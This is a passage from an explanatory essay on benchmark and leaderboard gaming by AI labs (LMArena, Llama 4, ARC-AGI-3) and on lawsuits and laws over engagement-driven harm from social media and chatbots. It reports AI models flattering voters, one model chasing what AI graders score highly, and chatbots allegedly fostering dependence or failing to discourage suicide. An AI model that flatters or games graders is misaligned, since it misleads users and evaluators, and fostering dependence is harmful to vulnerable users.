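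Anthropic's own research shows some of what its counts leave out. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers and interviewed 53. They said that 27 per cent of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. Some of that work was valuable, and some was small conveniences that had never been worth an engineer's time, so doubling output need not double value. Several also worried about losing the skills they needed to check Claude's work. Petre's study of newsrooms found only hints that rival expertise disappears once a metric is in use. Anthropic's engineers reported that risk themselves, though their worries don't establish that they have lost skills.

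Anthropic sells similar counts to its customers. Managers at firms that use Claude Code can open a dashboard that shows how many pull requests and lines of code their staff produced with it and lists the top contributors. Like Chartbeat, Anthropic supplies both the tool and the evidence that people are using it well, and it has a commercial reason to choose figures that look good.

At least one company has made the share of code written by AI a target. In September 2025 Armstrong announced that AI was writing about 40 per cent of Coinbase's code each day and that he wanted more than half by October. He added that people had to review and understand the code. Anthropic has a figure too, but nothing public shows that it is a goal, or that the company pays or promotes engineers for how much code they contribute or how much of it Claude writes. Amodei did predict in March 2025 that AI would be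 writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months, so his staff at least knew what he hoped to see.

The counts may matter more now that Anthropic has outside shareholders. On Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if that fails. Investors who accept the plan will look for signs that it is working, and code counts are among the few available. A high figure could also burden Anthropic, because its safety policy imposes extra requirements once AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, or is about to. Anthropic warned investors on 2 November that it might soon reach that point, and said eight days later that it had. Managers therefore have one reason to make AI's contribution look large and another to make it look small, which is unusual among the measures technology companies have shown investors.

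## Model leaderboards and benchmark scores as company goals

Labs also use benchmarks and leaderboards to show investors and customers how their newest model compares with competitors' models. A benchmark is a set of tasks on which researchers score many models, and a leaderboard is a public list of models ranked by score. Of the proxies labs use, these are the closest to researchers' own work. An engineer who improves a model can rarely tell how much revenue she added, but she can run a benchmark and get a score the same day.

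### From votes to a rating

The best-known leaderboard started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how people vote there. A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models to answer it, labelled only A and B. She can continue the conversation before she votes for A or B, calls it a tie, or rejects both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after she votes. Blind voting avoids one fault of the law school rankings, whose reputation survey let last year's list influence this year's answers.

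The site can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because some face weaker opponents than others. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, it uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that finds the set of ratings that best fits all the votes at once. On the usual scale, the formula for two models with ratings *R*_A and *R*_B is:

A's expected share of votes against B = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_B − *R*_A) / 400))

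Suppose, ignoring ties, that A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 60 of 100 against C. The odds of A beating B are 64/36, or 1.78, and 400 times the base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 100, so A's rating is 100 points higher than B's. By the same calculation, B's rating is 70 points higher than C's. A is therefore 170 points above C and would be expected to win about 73 of 100 votes against C, even if no visitor had compared the two.

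This works well if one model is better than another across tasks. If A is better at code and C is better at wedding speeches, the measured difference between them depends on what visitors ask for, and the rating doesn't show that.

Apart from its scale, this is the standard formula for training reward models on users' choices, and a small but steady preference affects the scores here too. If two models are equally accurate and 55 per cent of voters prefer the friendlier one, it will finish about 35 points ahead.

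### The Llama 4 submission

Voters may prefer one answer even when it is no more accurate than the other. Someone who asks a question because she doesn't know the answer can't easily tell which model got it right. A longer reply looks more thorough, headings and bullet points make a reply easier to skim, and a compliment is pleasant to read.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. Meta advertised "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417 on LMArena, according to launch text reproduced by the programmer and AI blogger Willison. That rating put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. People who tried the downloadable model soon noticed that it didn't write the expressive, emoji-filled answers that had won votes, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental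 version's contests with other models, in which its answers were consistently longer and more engaging. A reader commenting on Mowshowitz's newsletter said it was hard to find an answer from it that didn't start by praising the question.

Meta had disclosed that the version on LMArena was "optimized for conversationality" and that it often tried out several variants, AINews reported. Few readers would have understood "optimized for conversationality" to mean a different model from the one they could download. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledges that LMArena's rules did not specifically forbid customised models. In a statement quoted by Willison, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference", and said it was changing its own policies. LMArena then tested the downloadable version, which ranked below several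 older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

LMArena already had a partial remedy called Style Control, which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and adjusts the ratings to remove that effect. With Style Control on, the experimental Llama 4 fell from second place to fifth, according to The Decoder, which thought other developers probably tuned their models for the site in similar ways. Fifth was still far above the downloadable model's rank, so length and formatting don't seem to explain the whole gap. Flattery is harder for a program to detect than either of them.

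### Twenty-seven private versions

Singh and colleagues published their study of LMArena later that month. Their records covered about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers. They found that LMArena let some companies test several versions of a model under false names and publish only the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from a university laboratory. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images.

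Choosing the best of many results raises a score even if nothing has improved, because each rating rests on a limited number of votes and is partly luck. If the margin of error is about 20 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points above its true rating. To check this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same small model twice without telling LMArena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also entered two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

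The margins of error overlapped in both pairs, so neither gap shows that one entry was better. That supports the argument, since a company free to publish only the higher score would look better for no good reason. The likely size of the advantage is less clear, because Singh and colleagues give different figures for their simulation. In one passage they put the gain from testing ten versions at about 100 points, and in another they put the gain from testing twenty at about 50.

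Private testing may also explain some rapid changes at the top of the leaderboard. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it with another version the next day. Building a new model takes longer than a day, so Singh and colleagues inferred that the companies were testing several at once.

Every private version also collects visitors' questions, from which a developer can learn what future voters are likely to ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 per cent of the site's data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7 per cent. A single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34 per cent of a day's contests, while no model from Reka, a small start-up, took part in more than 3.3 per cent.

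To measure the effect of LMArena data, the researchers trained versions of one model on a fixed amount of material and varied the share that came from the site. Raising that share from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, but helped little on other tasks. A lab that trained this way would climb the leaderboard without making its model much more useful elsewhere, though the experiment doesn't show that any lab did so.

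Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a developer whose models were on the leaderboard. They began investigating after noticing that the site showed one of those models less often than its rivals' models. They disclosed this, and their main findings are based on counts that LMArena could check against its own records.

LMArena, now called Arena, said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that its rules had covered testing before release since March 2024. It planned to state that every developer could test several versions, and to mark the models it had retired. Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had almost stopped appearing, although the site listed only 47 as retired.

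Opening private testing to everyone is fairer, but it doesn't stop companies from picking their best result. Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many versions a company could test at once. LMArena argued that the bias from selection "vanishes rapidly". That is plausible for luck, because votes cast after a model's release will correct a score that started too high. But those votes won't correct the score of a model that flatters voters, since the new voters will like the flattery too.

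### One model, two scores

Most benchmarks avoid this problem because software marks the answers. Their scores still depend on the conditions of the test, as ARC-AGI shows. François Chollet designed this series to test whether a system can learn to solve puzzles unlike any it has seen. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 research contest on the second version attracted 1,455 teams, the best of which scored 24 per cent. By then four leading labs were including ARC-AGI scores in their documentation for new models. In September 2026 OpenAI put its score on the third version, 99.9 per cent, near the top of its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

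ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games without instructions. The player has to work out both the rules and the goal, and a model's score depends on how many moves it needs compared with people. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored only 7.8 per cent. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's engineers blamed the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest part of the record of play once it grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, Sol's score on the public practice games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

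According to The Decoder, the ARC Prize foundation, which runs the tests, replied that it used one standard setup to keep comparisons fair. When GPT-6 Astra came out, the foundation tested it both ways and published both results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The table adds two models from November.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to the developer's features |
| --- | --- | --- |
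| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Mowshowitz (2026) relayed ARC Prize's GPT-6.2 figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and gave Fable's 79 per cent in another post that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The 97.7 per cent is from ARC Prize's *Results*, which does not label the setup, but the score is too high to be from the standard one. If it is from the other setup, Anthropic was ahead on one and OpenAI on the other, and each could truthfully have advertised beating its rival.

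The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. The adapted setup let Astra remember its own reasoning, but the model still had to work out the games. OpenAI's customers can use the same features, so the higher score may be more relevant to them. The standard setup is better for comparing models that all get the same minimal help.

Astra's improvement doesn't depend on the choice of setup either. On the standard setup, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8 per cent in July to 70.3 per cent in November. On the adapted one, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize called it a "noticeable step-function change" in what leading models can do.

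A lab can still choose which number to publish. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort on each of two setups, and the twelve scores ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI sent journalists a draft announcement that gave a score of 98.6 per cent, then published a higher figure. OpenAI said such adjustments were normal because it always verifies results before publication. In ARC Prize's table, 98.6 is the score at maximum effort and 99.9 the score one level below "extra high", so OpenAI may have switched to the better run. The 1.3-point difference hardly matters here, but LMArena allowed the same kind of choice with private versions.

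### Are scores internal targets?

Labs work to raise their scores. Meta prepared dozens of versions of Llama 4 for LMArena, and OpenAI investigated a poor result on a set of puzzle games. Chollet seems to have expected such efforts. A Hacker News commenter quoted him as predicting that a leading model would master ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, depending on "how much it gets explicitly targeted", though one did so in about six months.

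None of this shows that anyone's quarterly goals or pay depended on a score. The evidence about AI labs is how they behaved, whereas for Facebook and YouTube there are emails and OKRs with numbers in them. A lab might also try to raise a low score because it suspects a real fault in the model, and benchmarks are meant to reveal such faults.

Even if scores do become targets, particular benchmarks should be easier to abandon than watch time was, because scores stop at 100 per cent, while YouTube could always aim for more hours. On the first version of ARC-AGI, the November models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tied at exactly 98.5 per cent, so it can no longer show which is best. The second version is also nearing its limit. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning contest score rose from 24 to 91 per cent in a year, which ended the contest's original format. ARC Prize is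 now considering how to test open-ended innovation. LMArena's ratings have no such limit, because they compare models only with each other, so a lab could chase first place there indefinitely.

Labs can also appeal to many rankings, as business schools could but law schools could not. In the month that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed the model behind Claude Fable 5.2 overall, but ahead of it in robotics and in building 3D scenes. Conflicting results should make surrogation less likely, but they also make it easier for marketing staff to find a ranking that puts their model first.

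Because outsiders use scores to compare models, labs would find it much harder to give up comparing scores than to give up any one test. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that investors were judging billions of dollars of investment by LMArena's ratings. Customers can judge models for themselves more easily than investors can, since a firm choosing a coding model can try several on its own bugs before buying. If a lab stopped publishing scores, other people would still test its models, much as U.S. News went on ranking Yale.

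High scores didn't make GPT-6.2 Astra popular. Mowshowitz found it extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and "very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". Most of the reactions he collected were negative. Sam Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with" and said it would prioritise this in upcoming releases. Software can mark a puzzle game, but OpenAI will have to ask people whether a model is nice to work with or watch whether they come back, and both methods favoured flattery in 2025.

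## Lawsuits and regulation: what engagement goals now cost

Outsiders know about Facebook's targets for time spent mainly because people sued the company. In an American civil case, each side can demand the other's relevant documents before trial, a process called discovery. This helps plaintiffs when the defendant manages by metrics, because its plans contain its goals and its test reports record how each proposed change affected the metrics. EPIC, a privacy campaign group, noted that the states suing Meta had relied heavily on the company's own research and messages.

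A goal for time spent proves little by itself, since most businesses want people to use their products more. A company looks much worse if it worked out how much a safety feature would reduce engagement and then rejected it. Volichenko described such a decision in his testimony about Instagram's break reminders. He also said that people at Meta had told him his wellbeing team existed mainly to protect the company in upcoming lawsuits, as Ortutay reported.

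The reminders also hurt Meta because it published only the flattering figure on their use. When users still had to switch them on, Meta announced that more than 90 per cent of those who did so had kept them on. Internal documents put use among teenagers at 1.8 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Adam Mosseri testified that Instagram's Take a Break feature helped less*. Both figures may be accurate, but Mosseri confirmed in court that Meta had never told parents the second.

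### The first verdicts

Two juries ruled against Meta within a day of each other in March 2026. In the Los Angeles case, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM said she had become addicted to Instagram and YouTube as a child. Zuckerberg and Goodrow had denied that their companies were trying to maximise the time users spent, but the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded her a total of $6 million.

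Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, or about $6 million every sixteen minutes, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). The award matters more as a guide to what the thousands of other cases might cost. It also isn't final. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that the trial judge had let the verdict stand, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

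New Mexico's case was much more expensive. The state accused Meta of endangering children and breaking its consumer protection law. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed penalties of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. In August the court ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards reducing the harm, and limited under-18s' accounts to 90 hours a month. Meta is challenging both judgments, according to Fortune's *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement* (2026).

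When a penalty is a fixed sum multiplied by the number of violations, it can grow with the number of users. A company that raises its monthly active users (MAU) may therefore owe more.

### What a school district could not sue over

Two legal protections limit such cases. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally shields online companies from liability for what other people post. The First Amendment protects some of the companies' own choices about what to publish. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the combined federal cases in California, had to separate complaints about a product's design from complaints about its content.

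Her list appears in *Order Denying Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), which the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued in February. Breathitt County, a school district in rural Kentucky, was suing Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat for the cost of dealing with pupils' compulsive use. The table gives the parts of the list that concern engagement.

| Could support the district's claims | Could not |
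| --- | --- |
| Weak age checks | Using algorithms to promote addictive engagement |
| Weak parental controls | Setting no default limits on how long or how often people use the app |
| Offering no limits that users can switch on themselves | Failing to block use at night or during school hours |
| Making accounts harder to delete than to create | Timing and grouping notifications to promote addiction |
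| | Giving a feed no beginning or end |

The district could sue because the apps gave pupils no optional time limits, but not because they failed to limit use by default. Yet the evidence in the order includes Meta's projection that more than 99 per cent of teenagers on Instagram would not use an optional limit. The district could not sue over the algorithms at all, although they did most to turn an engagement goal into what people saw.

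Engagement goals still counted as evidence. Gonzalez Rogers let the district's case go to trial, citing documents showing that Meta was unwilling to launch a default time limit that would reduce growth and engagement. She also quoted a Meta employee who wrote in 2015 that the company needed to optimise for "sneaking a look at your phone under your desk" during chemistry. Whether it would be fair to admit evidence about the features on the right of the table was a separate question.

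She generally refused to keep business information secret in documents more than three years old. YouTube took four years to reach its goal of a billion hours a day, so under that rule a memo announcing a similar goal could become public before the deadline.

Other courts have ruled differently. PPC Land reports that the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April that Section 230 did not bar the state's design claims against Meta, and that a federal judge ruled in August that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. In a suit against California, Meta (2025) had argued that such feeds are protected because choosing and arranging other people's posts is a form of expression. If the August ruling stands, states will find it easier to regulate what recommender systems are optimized for.

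### Meta's two-hour limit

In June Gonzalez Rogers also refused to decide the states' case against Meta before trial because she found real disputes about deception and harmful design, JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reported. Four states began their trial in Oakland on 18 August, and Meta settled eight days later without admitting wrongdoing. The judge worried about loopholes and teenagers whose parents would not supervise them, but said she would not prolong the case "for a tweak", according to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper. She entered the judgment the same day.

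Reports of the agreement's cost range from about $17 billion to $18 billion. PPC Land calculated that the scheduled payments add up to $16.68 billion over ten years. Money for the states' legal costs and for older complaints about users' data brings the total to $17.2 billion. The $18 billion figure seems to include a separate deal with Texas.

Only about $12.2 billion of the $17.2 billion is guaranteed. That averages $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6 per cent of Meta's revenue in 2025. The most the states could receive is slightly more than Meta's profit in one recent quarter. An expert quoted in WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* called the sum "hardly a body blow".

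The restrictions may cost Meta more than the payments. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main defaults for users under 18, which include:

- a limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift
- no access between midnight and 6 a.m. without a parent's permission
- no notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days

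The two hours cover Facebook and Instagram together. The notification rules have exceptions, and messages can still come through during school hours. The agreement also requires Meta, by late December 2026, to interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day and offer them a chronological feed. Meta has until late February 2027 to introduce the daily limit and the night block.

Several of these measures correct things the school district could not sue over, such as the lack of default time limits. The states had different claims, including that Meta had deceived the public, and Meta had estimated that penalties in their case could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought penalties that large were very unlikely, but even a small chance of them is a reason to concede more than a court might order.

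Meta once set targets for raising time spent, and it will now have a legal maximum of two hours for teenagers. But the limit is also a proxy. Messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards it, so Meta can gain by getting teenagers interested in longer videos. The agreement forbids Meta from suggesting those videos or its messaging service at the moment a teenager reaches the limit.

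Béjar objected that the agreement lets Meta define harm. He told Ortutay and Grantham-Philips (2026), in *Time limits and a midnight cutoff*, that two hours of cigarettes a day would still be bad for someone. He wanted Meta to deal with the effects of its recommendations. The chronological feed helps only users who choose it or whose parents choose it for them.

The states also required Meta to set an annual target for finding and removing accounts of users it suspects are under 13, and an independent auditor will check the results. Béjar had testified that the company had "no goals, no metrics" for checking these users' ages, as PBS's *With time limits and stronger age checks, Meta's new rules for kids* reported. The lawyers who had used Meta's metrics against it evidently thought that a target with a deadline would influence its staff.

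About $5 billion of the settlement depends on YouTube, TikTok and Snap accepting similar limits, and on the most profitable of them making comparable payments. If all three accept the limits, Meta's will tighten to one hour per app and a night block from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. AEI's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* points out that shared limits would reduce the disadvantage of being the only large platform to restrict teenagers. Gonzalez Rogers doubted that the three companies would agree, since they weren't parties to the case.

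New platforms can join the list of competitors, but the agreement excludes products whose main function is an AI chatbot. OpenAI's rules therefore don't affect whether Meta's limits tighten, and a teenager who reaches Instagram's limit can still open ChatGPT.

### Chatbots in court

Families had begun suing chatbot companies well before Meta settled. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. They alleged that the company had designed GPT-4o to foster psychological dependence through features such as its memory and its tendency to agree with users. They later also alleged that OpenAI had weakened its rules on conversations about suicide to keep people engaged. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

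That November, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, alleging that OpenAI had rushed out GPT-4o despite internal warnings about sycophancy and had built it to maximise engagement. One of the groups behind the suits, the Social Media Victims Law Center, had already represented plaintiffs against social media companies. So its lawyers know which documents to ask for, such as the A/B test results for OpenAI's April 2025 update.

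Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. The attorneys general allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They say ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies.

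The main claim in that account is deception about safety, so the states may not need to prove that OpenAI had an engagement goal. But metrics can be evidence of what a company knew and didn't tell the public, as Instagram's 1.8 per cent figure was. They can also contradict a company's promises. OpenAI has said it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, so a memo setting a target for time would be very awkward for the company. The known memo, from October 2025, set a target for daily users.

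Chatbot companies may find Section 230 less useful than Meta did, because the plaintiffs object to words the company's own model wrote. The First Amendment may not protect them either. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a lawsuit against Character.AI over Sewell Setzer's death to proceed, and said she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties settled before any higher court ruled on the question.

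In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they measure harm to children. The FTC uses such orders to collect information without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, though they can lead to enforcement later. OpenAI and Character.AI said they would cooperate. If xAI was still using user active seconds, it would presumably have had to mention the metric to answer fully.

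### Reminders every three hours

In 2025, New York and California passed laws requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York's law, in force since November 2025, also requires companies to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to give a similar reminder to users they know are minors and suggest that they take a break. It also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000.

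An early version of the California bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from encouraging more use or rewarding people at unpredictable intervals, but legislators removed that requirement. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed a second bill, which would have kept children away from companion chatbots that might foreseeably put engagement ahead of safety rules. He thought its restrictions were so broad that they could amount to banning minors from using chatbots.

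The two laws therefore leave companies free to choose what they train a chatbot to maximise. A teenager who talks to one for two hours every night will never see a three-hour reminder. Neither reminder rule would stop a chatbot from hinting that it has one more thing to say in order to delay a user who is leaving. OpenAI welcomed California's law and had little reason to object, since it had already added break reminders to ChatGPT.

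### Fewer goals or fewer records?

The risk of liability may lead a company to drop an engagement goal, or to keep the goal but stop writing it down. There is some evidence that it has led companies to drop such goals for children. Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats while it was facing lawsuits, and Meta turned on Instagram's break reminders for teenagers after states sued it. But Facebook moved away from time-spent goals in 2017 and 2018, years before those suits, so liability doesn't explain that change well.

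Companies still seem to set engagement goals for adult users. Two months after the Raines sued OpenAI, Turley circulated a written target to increase the company's daily users by 5 per cent.

Google provides the clearest evidence that companies hide their goals. In 2019 it deleted its query target from a draft of its OKRs because it was concerned about investors, not courts. This became public in an antitrust case, in which Judge Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 that he was taken aback by how far Google had gone to avoid leaving a paper trail.

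In October 2025 a judge in Washington, D.C. found that Meta's lawyers had advised staff to remove or limit research findings about harm to teenagers to reduce the company's liability. Meta said these were ordinary discussions between lawyers and clients, and that nobody had destroyed any findings. When Gonzalez Rogers approved the settlement in August 2026, she too raised concerns about how Meta was handling lawyer-client confidentiality, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

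These cases show companies controlling what they record. None shows a company secretly keeping an engagement goal for fear of being sued, although a successful secret would leave little evidence. Companies are also limited in what they can hide, because engineers can't run an A/B test on a metric, or train a model on it, unless software records it. Managers can more easily rename the number, as Meta did when its executives had "milestones" for time spent and its teams had no goals for it. Discovery would still turn up the data, but a jury might find it harder to tell what the company wanted.

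Lawsuits have reached chatbots much sooner than they reached social media. The table lists the earliest known engagement goals, the first large group of suits or the first prominent suit, and any penalty over harm from use. It omits the FTC's $5 billion fine against Facebook in 2019 because that case was about privacy.

| Company | Early metric goal | Suits over harm from use | Penalty by early December 2026 |
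| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Facebook (Meta) | Monthly users, from 2007; time spent, by 2015 | 2022 | $375 million in New Mexico in March 2026, about 19 years after the first goal and 11 after the second |
| YouTube | A billion hours a day, set in 2012 | 2022 | A share of the $6 million Los Angeles award, 14 years later |
| OpenAI | 5 per cent more daily users, set in October 2025 | August 2025 | No large penalty known |
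| Character.AI | No public target | October 2024 | No large penalty known; private settlements in January 2026 |

OpenAI faced a prominent suit over dependence before it had its first known target for daily users. Facebook had counted monthly users for about 15 years before the federal courts combined the cases against it. Lawyers had already learned how to bring these cases by the time they sued OpenAI, and a chatbot's logs preserve exactly what it told the user, whereas KGM's lawyers had to connect years of scrolling to her illness. An earlier suit doesn't necessarily lead to an earlier payout. The social media cases took more than three years to reach a verdict after the federal courts combined cases, and the Raines' suit was fifteen months old in December 2026.
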